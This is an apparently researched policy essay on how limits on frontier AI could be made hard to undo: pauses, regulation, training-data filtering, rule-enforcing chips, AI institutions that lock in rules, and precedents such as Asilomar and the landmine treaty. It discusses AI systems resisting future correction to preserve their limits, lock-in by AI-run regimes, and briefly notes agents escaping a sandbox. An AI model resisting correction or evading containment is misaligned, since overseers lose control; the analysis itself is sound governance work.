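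A wait of this kind delays progress less than one might expect, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On the other hand, the delays add up over several generations. Two estimates of the total effect appeared within days, by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

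| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and he generously assumes that developers apply the longer wait to every small improvement from January 2027. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both come from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. If that model is wrong about how fast AI will improve itself, both estimates are wrong.

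In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait produces a delay of about a third of a year. The delay per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait, so a one-year delay would probably require a wait of six months or more.

The six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities even less, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland estimates the delay at two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. But the postponement was meant to secure the next model before it exists, and a developer can do that in six weeks without slowing the field.

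### The law Amodei proposes

Amodei doesn't claim that Anthropic's own measures are enough. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His essay of 30 November outlines a federal law for frontier AI companies.

These companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work within each company. Companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The government would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had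 improved to match.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay leaves the values of these thresholds to an agency such as CAISI. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

This is much more specific than OpenAI's evolving limits, and it gives the decision to somebody outside the industry. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October gave that outsider much less power. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text came out, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the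 language on state law. The essay names no bill or sponsor, so nobody can yet tell which version Anthropic will lobby for.

Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI can be built safely, but this is the weakest kind of if-then commitment because the trigger is a change in the company's own opinion. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, since the objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

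Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then slowly. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei's plan makes sense if a year or two is enough, and most of their disagreement comes from that estimate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar, who wants a ban, as saying that blog posts are "nice" but laws are "better."

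### What would make a promise bind

A company's pause is a precommitment only if someone else can detect a breach and penalize the company for it. A pause that the company can end whenever it likes doesn't meet this standard, even if the company is sincere.

Outside evaluators can help show what happens inside a developer. In September Anthropic promised a team of them roughly the access of an employee, modelled on the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. An outsider could hardly have learned this any other way. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence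 METR found most informative, and thezvi complains that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect their trade secrets. Unlike bank supervisors, who are backed by a regulator that can fine the bank, these evaluators can only report what they find.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a way to check the waiting period that would reveal fewer secrets. The developer files a hash of each saved version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. For a fixed number of days after filing, perhaps ten at first and eventually 90, employees may use that version only for safety testing. The auditor can establish when the waiting period began without seeing the weights, and can allow early use of one named version in an emergency. Someone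 would still have to inspect the company's logs to find out which model did which job.

Corporate structure has a weaker record. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Slashdot reports that the board unanimously approved removing the pause promise. The directors may well have believed this served the public, but if so, the structure protects a promise only as long as they think keeping it is wise. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the directors' duty, because American law reserves that right for shareholders.

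Contracts can bind a developer firmly, but the largest ones now make it harder for developers to limit themselves. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The part it cannot cancel is roughly $414 billion, or about $41 billion a year if spread evenly. Even if the computers served customers during a pause in training, the company would have to keep revenue growing to pay its bills, and it would usually do that by releasing new models. A developer that wanted to be able to pause could negotiate the right to postpone deliveries during a safety halt, though it would presumably pay more.

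Promises are more likely to work when rivals match them, at least for measures that demand little of a company. Amodei relies on what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take an interest in it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI agreed to host outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did. Slowing down demands much more of a company than hosting evaluators. Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

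A promise to pause only if every rival does may also never take effect. If five rivals must pause and each has an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others, all five will pause only about one time in three. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed an Anthropic pledge of this sort as one the company would never have to keep. A promise to match the two or three closest competitors would be easier to trigger, but even that may need the government's help. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

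California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, attaches a legal penalty to developers' promises. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $1 million every 13 minutes, based on Epoch AI's estimate. Developers can also write the framework with the fine in mind, and thezvi notes that Anthropic has one document for the California law and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can still drop a promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

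## Technical means of making a limit hard to remove

A technical limit is harder to undo than a promise, because someone has to retrain a model, replace chips or overcome an AI system that enforces the rule. Developers can already build some limits into a model. Chips that enforce rules are still in development, and AI that upholds a rule across generations exists only in theory.

### Deleting a model

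A developer that regrets training a model can delete its weights. The developer then loses whatever the model would have earned, and safety researchers can no longer study it. Nobody can recover the weights once every copy is gone, but the developer still has its data, code and engineers, so it can train a similar model again. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, retraining after three years would take about 4% of the original compute. Deleting the code and data as well would slow the developer down, though its engineers would remember much of what they had done.

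Deletion mostly gains time, and it gains the most when no other developer is close to building the same thing. Rivals can't rely on deletion in an agreement because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers often let a model learn dangerous material and then train it further not to answer questions about it. The knowledge stays in the weights, so people who can modify the model can often make it answer again. A developer could instead remove the material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

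In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the ones it judged harmless, about half. Running the second program took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

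The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology, as a proxy for more directly dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, compared with about 25% by guessing at random, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models got right from the answer options alone and added a version that hides the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects.

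The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on harmless encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid the added safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove an added safeguard by accident, a risk that filtering avoids.

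Filtering can still fail. Enough further training may teach a model what it missed, and a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Combining filtering with other safeguards helped, but no combination stopped every attack. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 305 million tokens of further training isn't much. It equals about 0.06% of the amount of text used in the original training. Good material may be harder to get than computing power, since the fairly harmless data and test questions they relied on cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were also far weaker than today's leading systems, and a highly capable model might work out some of the missing facts.

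Filtering training data seems to work for specific facts but not for general behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model can't help with a weapon without precise facts, which appear in few documents, but can be abusive without them. Superintelligence doesn't depend on a small set of documents either. A developer might leave out research on AI, but a model could probably recover much of it from general skill in mathematics and programming. Filtering could therefore support a ban on help with biological weapons, but it can't do much for a ban on superintelligence.

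Filtering training data also restricts users more than developers. Someone who downloads a filtered model has to find the missing material and pay for the training, while the developer can train its next model without the filter. A developer that keeps its weights private can also let approved users consult the missing material in a separate database.

### Chips that enforce rules

A chip could check what its owner asks it to do, and either block forbidden work or report it to an inspector. One such proposal, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", would allow the rules to change after the chips are in use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites an estimate from the proposal's developers that the technology might still need "several years". In the meantime, factories will go on making chips without it. Broadcom alone would add more than three million a year at the rate it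 was shipping Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. A government would have to collect these chips or wait for them to wear out.

Patell and Guest point out that blocking models with threatening abilities may not be enough, because a model without them could still contribute to research that leads to new weapons. A rule strict enough to prevent this might also block a lot of useful science.

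If rules can be changed, how well they hold depends on who may change them. Nuclear weapons have locks called permissive action links, which stop an individual from firing without authorisation but don't restrain the armed forces as a whole. If one government controls the rules on its chips, the next government can remove them. If several governments must all agree to any change, the limit is about as hard to lift as a treaty among them, but any one of them can block a correction that the others need.

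A country could bind itself without special chips by keeping ordinary ones abroad and using them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them if the owner broke its promise. Patell and Guest call this idea speculative and see problems with it. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, since a number that looks large today might be trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI. Such a country might also take its chips back by force, although the host could try to destroy them first.

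| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | How someone could undo it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with built-in rules | Forbidden work on those chips | New designs; less privacy for owners | Defeat the protection, change the rules or use ordinary chips | Perhaps several years away |
| Chips kept abroad | Their use by an owner that breaks its promise | The host gains power over the owner | Seize them or build more at home | Speculative proposal |
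| Destruction of chips | Large training runs, until new chips arrive | Many of today's AI services | Make more chips | Needs no new technology |
| Destruction of chip factories | Large-scale chip production | Advanced chips for other purposes | Rebuild the factories | Needs no new technology |

Destroying chips achieves little if the factories that make them keep running. Destroying both would have a longer effect, perhaps lasting the decade or more that Scher and colleagues allowed for rebuilding. But people would still know how to train models. If training methods kept improving threefold each year for ten years, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about two. Progress would probably be much slower without chips for experiments, but the example shows why destroying hardware can't permanently limit capability unless research slows as well.

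### AI that enforces a rule for generations

A limit enforced by chips or AI models can lapse when the chips fail or the models go out of date. An AI system that could repair itself, defend itself and check its own replacements might enforce a limit for much longer. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. A ban on superintelligence would have much the same form.

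Written laws leave out most of what their writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, the founders of an institution could store an AI system that had studied their intentions in detail, and later generations could ask it how the institution's rules apply to a new case. Computers can keep such a system intact by storing several copies and following the majority wherever they differ. If each copy has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of an error at a given point, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world prevents a local disaster from destroying them all.

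The next step, executing intentions, is to get AI systems to carry out the rule faithfully. Developers can't yet do this reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the task is easier than the general problem of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough. It could be slow and expensive, because an institution without serious rivals would not have to compete, and it could get some borderline cases wrong. However, the systems would have to keep learning about the world, and this might gradually change their goals. As a safeguard, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system for important decisions, brief them in different ways and compare their conclusions. Systems on long jobs could work under supervisors that had learned less, so their goals would have had less chance to change.

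The final step is preventing disruption. An institution with unrivalled economic and military power could use AI systems that don't age or die in place of officials and soldiers, who might join a coup. It could watch for people building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, or leaving for space to do so. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of the extreme case, in which one AI system watches each person. In 2022, hardware with about the computing power of a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent. Natural disasters would be a minor threat to an institution that needed neither crops nor sunlight.

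This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.
- Its makers have solved the easier version of the alignment problem, which may take them some time after AGI arrives.
- A large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself.
- The institution tries to keep its power, and does not meet a stronger alien civilisation.

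The three researchers don't predict that anyone will build such an institution. They also don't claim that the future depends heavily on early choices, since few people may want an institution that even its founders could never change. They think extreme stability might not take much effort, because values might settle by default once people stopped ageing and had invented all the major technologies.

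They consider the parts of the argument about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and the part about executing intentions less certain. They know of no convincing objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of drift. One difficulty is that a majority vote removes only errors that differ from copy to copy, so if the original system misunderstood the rule, its perfect copies would share the error and the vote wouldn't correct it.

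A limit on AI may not have to last anywhere near a million years, since a century might be enough for people to learn how to build superintelligence safely. To have a 90% chance of surviving a million years, a rule can have at most about a one-in-ten-million chance of failing each year. If it only has to survive a century with the same probability, the annual risk can be as high as one in 950, about 10,000 times higher.

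Timing is a bigger problem for supporters of a ban. Before AI could enforce one, developers would have to build and align a system that matches people at every task and commands overwhelming force. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution might have to prohibit any AI more advanced than its own, because its systems could struggle to supervise smarter ones. A ban on superintelligence could therefore help such an institution survive. But the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development well before an AI enforcer existed, and AI enforcement would not help governments in the intervening years.

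### Guarantees that must survive into successor systems

Patell and Guest consider a narrower promise. They ask whether the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival, even once it could do so easily. Without that assurance, rivals might attack first if the United States seemed likely to gain overwhelming power from AI.

Ordinary promises are too weak to make a limit hard to remove. Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government, and it would lose 20 in reputation by breaking its promise. It still comes out 80 ahead, so it will make the promise, wait and then break it. Spending 20 in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because that money is gone whatever the government does later. Only a penalty of at least 100 would deter it, and a country with overwhelming power may have little to fear from penalties.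 Rivals also know that new leaders can take office, and that the same leaders may want different things once they have such power.

Patell and Guest call the alternative a foreclosure guarantee, which would make the forbidden act extremely difficult or impossible. American AI systems might lack the abilities the act requires, or reliably refuse to use them for it. Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems and that nobody had retrained the known ones.

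Even if a guarantee works perfectly in one AI system, the next system might not have it. AI already helps to develop new AI, so a system that refused to attack other countries might still help to build a successor that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help develop a successor without the same guarantee. This would have to work in every generation. If each new generation independently has a 99% chance of keeping the guarantee, the chance that it survives 20 generations is about 82%. At 95% per generation, the chance falls to about 36%. If developers released a new generation every six months, 20 generations would take ten years.

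A limit built to be hard to remove would conflict with corrigibility, which is developers' ability to change an AI system's goals when they find a mistake. A system that protected its limits from every future developer would have to resist some of those changes, and could resist a necessary correction. Filtering training data doesn't have this drawback, because a developer can train the next model without the filter, but for the same reason it can't guarantee anything about that model.

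Patell and Guest conclude that a credible guarantee would be hard to give if rivals were certain that the United States would gain such power and wanted to use it against them. But rivals are likely to be unsure about both, so weaker measures might be enough to prevent an attack, and they might need to last only until the rivals caught up. A temporary guarantee is therefore more useful than the theory of million-year institutions suggests, and it is easier to correct than a permanent one.

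### The same lock on a bad rule

These methods can entrench a bad rule as well as a good one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a hypothetical in which Stalin trains an AI system to imitate him closely and puts copies of it throughout the party leadership, the police and the army. Without outside interference, his regime might never have ended. A later dictator might not need surveillance if most of the population consisted of AI systems designed to support the regime.

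MacAskill also explains how temporary control could become permanent. Suppose a world government can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such stages would cover more than a million years. If each stage had an independent 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 17% chance of lasting that long. At 99%, the chance would be 84%. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

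He thinks that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, and that most of this reduction will not come from human extinction or an AI takeover, though he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that leaders may have to make many such choices in a hurry. They imagine history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours. People who choose a permanent rule under such pressure are likely to get some of it wrong.

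Some stability may still be needed to stop a worse regime from making itself permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists any change not made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The same reasoning applies to a conditional prohibition.

A stored AI judge could help distinguish a change of mind based on new evidence from a loss of resolve. Nobody can consult a person's earlier self, but officials could restart the original AI judge, show it the new safety research and ask whether the condition for lifting a ban now holds. Whoever chooses the evidence could skew the answer, and the judge might have to absorb so much new information that its own goals changed. An institution that feared any change could refuse to show it anything unsettling, and Finnveden and colleagues write that an extremely cautious one might halt philosophy and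 technology altogether.

Automatic punishments raise the same conflict on a smaller scale. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to a country's military data centres if sensors detect that it has struck first. An aggressor may escape the punishment if officials can override the switch, but a false alarm could disarm an innocent country if nobody can. The 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme compromised by returning sanctions automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This design was workable because the Council had time to consider the complaint, which a government under attack might not have.

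There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could achieve the stability these researchers describe. Every past regime has faced upheaval. MacAskill answers that this upheaval came from rulers' deaths, rivals and unexpected inventions, and that advanced AI could remove all three causes. Removing death may matter less than he expects, though. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Finnveden and colleagues also worry that a central system could have a security flaw that would let an attacker disrupt the whole world at once.

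The experimental evidence for permanent rules is also discouraging. Ordinary further training quickly undid the added safeguards in O'Brien's experiments, and OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a sandbox in 2026. Future methods may be far better, but developers can't yet make an AI system's behaviour last through routine retraining, let alone through successors that nobody has designed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a ban on superintelligence permanent by technical means. It also leaves some time, before such means work, to decide who should be allowed to use them and for which rules.

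## What happened to limits on other technologies

No limit on advanced AI is old enough for anyone to know whether it will last. Limits on other technologies are decades old, and some have failed. In the six cases below, whether a limit lasted seems to have depended more on how much anyone wanted to undo it than on how hard it was to undo.

| Limit | What it covers | Who can undo it | Main pressure | Position in December 2026 |
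|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar pause (1974–75) | Some gene-splicing experiments | The scientists who agreed to it | Medical and commercial promise | Lifted after seven months; later rules relaxed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Making and keeping biological weapons | Any member, for itself | Fear of rivals' secret programmes | In force; the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| 14-day rule (British law since 1990) | Growing human embryos in the laboratory | Parliament, in Britain | Research on miscarriage and disease | In force; under review |
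| Antarctic mining ban (1998) | All mining | All the voting states together | Possible oil and minerals | In force; hardly tested |
| Landmine treaty (1999) | Making, keeping and using antipersonnel mines | Any member, for itself, except in wartime | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 162 members; five have left |
| Destruction of the smallpox stocks | The last known samples of the virus | Nobody, once it happens | Research on vaccines and drugs | Postponed repeatedly |

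### Limits that nobody was ready to break

The 14-day rule forbids scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, or past the first sign of a body plan if that appears sooner. An American ethics board proposed it in 1979, and Britain made it law in 1990 on the advice of a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The stem-cell biologist Lovell-Badge (2022) reported in *The 14-day rule* that 12 of the 22 leading research countries had this limit. Another had a seven-day limit, five banned embryo research, and four, including the United States, had no specific legal limit.

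For decades the rule did not restrict scientists' work, because nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to approach the limit. In 2016 two teams reached 13 days, according to Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*. Both teams then ended their experiments, although one worked in New York, where no law required it to stop.

Pressure to relax the 14-day limit followed quickly. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines carry unusual weight in the United States, replaced the limit with case-by-case review. It didn't consult the public beforehand, partly because of the cost and time. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, but only Parliament can make that change. The Nuffield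 Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies the ethics of medicine and biology, notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, rather than because their methods fail.

The 14-day legal limit on embryo research has held so far. The Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research, but the new law kept a 14-day maximum (Infobae, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026). In early December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was still asking people in Britain to consider three possible futures for the rule (*Public dialogue*). The scientists' own guideline lasted five years after laboratory techniques reached the limit, while the British statute has lasted ten. A statute is harder to change because a government has to find parliamentary time for a subject that divides voters,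 while a scientific society can drop a guideline by itself.

Warnock set the limit on human embryo research in days because "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). Fourteen days also means the same thing as techniques improve, while a fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year. But scientists can avoid the rule by growing embryo-like structures from stem cells, because British law doesn't cover these structures. Australia treats them much like embryos, and the Nuffield Council says this has effectively halted research on them there. Legislators who define superintelligence face a similar choice between a narrow definition that developers can get around and a broad one that stops harmless work.

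Antarctica's mining ban has faced even less pressure. In 1988, governments negotiated a convention that would have permitted mining, but Australia and France refused to accept it. In 1991, governments signed the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. It took effect in January 1998.

The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, changing it requires the agreement of every consultative party (a state with a vote on Antarctic affairs). From 2048, any of them may call a review conference. A change to the ban would then need ratification by all 26 states that had a vote in 1991, and a binding set of rules for mining would have to be in force first. A country can leave only if a conference adopts a change that hasn't taken effect within three years. It can then give notice and leave two years later.

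The design suits a limit meant to last, because it schedules a review but keeps the ban in place if the states can't agree. We don't know whether it would survive a serious attempt to mine. Digging through thick ice, or drilling in a sea full of icebergs, costs more than getting the same materials elsewhere. Russian surveys of offshore oil and gas have raised suspicion, though Russia describes them as science.

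### A pause that scientists lifted themselves

Molecular biologists briefly paused research they wanted to do. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

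In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research, turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within about three years.

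Much of the relaxation seems to reflect what researchers learned about the risk. They tested for the feared harm, and in one series of experiments, mice exposed to bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA almost never became infected. No known epidemic has come from this kind of work in the half-century since. But the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the restricted experiments, and an industry was waiting for their decision. Genentech, founded in 1976, was using bacteria to make human insulin two years later.

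Asilomar is the best precedent for a conditional, temporary limit on AI. Scientists paused their own experiments before anyone required them to, and they used the pause to sort experiments by risk. But Asilomar gives little reason to think that a pause in a profitable field can last long. The National Institutes of Health could also enforce its guidelines simply by withholding grants. Governments can't do the same for the largest AI models, because private investors pay for them.

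### Weapons bans under threat

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no expiry date and no inspectorate to check compliance.

The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments, expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing. Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine business, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military origin only in 1992.

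Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. But President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, with little loss of military strength because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Soviet government broke the agreement partly because it couldn't tell that the United States was complying, and inspections might have prevented this.

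Still, no member has ever left the convention, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn on three months' notice, but it chose to stay and lie about its weapons program for almost two decades. Shared disgust at these weapons did much more to maintain public support for the ban than to prevent secret work on them.

Several members of the landmine treaty, by contrast, left openly. They had promised "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep antipersonnel mines, and to destroy their stockpiles within four years of joining (UNMAS, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*). Russia never joined. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, five members on its borders reconsidered. Estonia (2025) told the other members that it had reassessed its needs because of the "drastically deteriorated security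 environment". According to MAG, a charity that clears mines, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, with Finland due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had been a member since 2003 and Poland only since 2012 (The Free Press Journal, *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*).

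The treaty's exit clause requires six months' notice and doesn't let a country leave during an armed conflict. This prevents a lawful exit when mines are most tempting, but it also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave early. All five countries that left did so while they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Ukraine has kept making and using mines, some of them 3D-printed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

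Destroying the old stockpiles has delayed the return of mines only slightly. Finland plans to start making a million of them in 2028, about two years after it left the treaty banning them. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and its officials have mentioned exporting mines to allies.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain that total, because the first took effect in the last week of the year, and Myanmar and Syria, which had the most casualties, never joined. The treaty has not collapsed and still has 162 members. Abramson puts its membership at 166 before the five left, and Lebanon has joined. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. The withdrawals should still worry anyone planning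 an AI treaty, because the members who left were among those with the strongest reason to want the weapon.

### The smallpox virus nobody will destroy

Destroying the last known smallpox samples would be an irreversible limit. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept the samples. A WHO committee recommended destroying them by the end of 1993. Governments later set a deadline of June 1999, postponed it to 2002, and then stopped setting a firm date so that research on vaccines and drugs could continue. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) reports that both countries still had their samples in freezers in August 2026, and that the samples would be infectious if someone thawed them correctly.

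Governments can easily defend each postponement by citing option value, because if they wait, they can still destroy the virus samples next year. But the same argument will apply next year. If they always find it decisive, they will never destroy the samples, even if most of them believe they eventually should.

The delay has also made destroying the stocks less useful. Six forgotten samples turned up in an American laboratory, and Asher stresses that nobody knows what other samples exist. Scientists published the virus's genome in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team described building the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Destroying the official stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good, much as deleting a model's weights doesn't stop someone else from training a similar model.

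### A limit set before the technology exists

The debate on mirror life is closer to the one on superintelligence, because scientists want to rule out something that nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in *Science*, that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that natural predators might not control their spread. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

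They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support work towards them, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger isn't real. Kate Adamala, one of the most prominent of them, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

The hard question is again which precursors to limit. Chemists want mirror molecules for drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 38 authors didn't oppose that research. Mirror ribosomes are a harder case. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make such drugs easier to produce but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. At meetings in 2025, scientists argued about where to stop between mirror molecules and mirror cells.

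So far, mirror life has been better suited than AI to an early limit. A mirror bacterium has no obvious customers, the people able to build one belong to a small field, and most of the benefits come from mirror molecules, which don't require the organism. But the recommendations aren't binding, so if a living mirror cell became valuable, funders and governments would need rules with penalties.

### How often people hold back

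Six famous cases can't show how common restraint is. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has been compiling a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control as a weapon, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. In his most useful count, governments started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which implies that about three-quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal.

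Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they hear much more about dangerous weapons that were built than about those that nobody built. Suppose governments considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and gave up 40. If historians know of all 60 but only four of the 40, they will estimate the rate of restraint at about 6% instead of 40%. Historians may also misread the cases they do find, because once a government has dropped a project, it is easy to assume that the technology would never have worked.

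Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, made a similar argument in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She thinks societies commonly slow technologies out of caution, sometimes excessive caution. Her dozen or so examples include human cloning, gene drives, geoengineering and nuclear energy. Such caution can do great harm. In another of her examples, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year worldwide.

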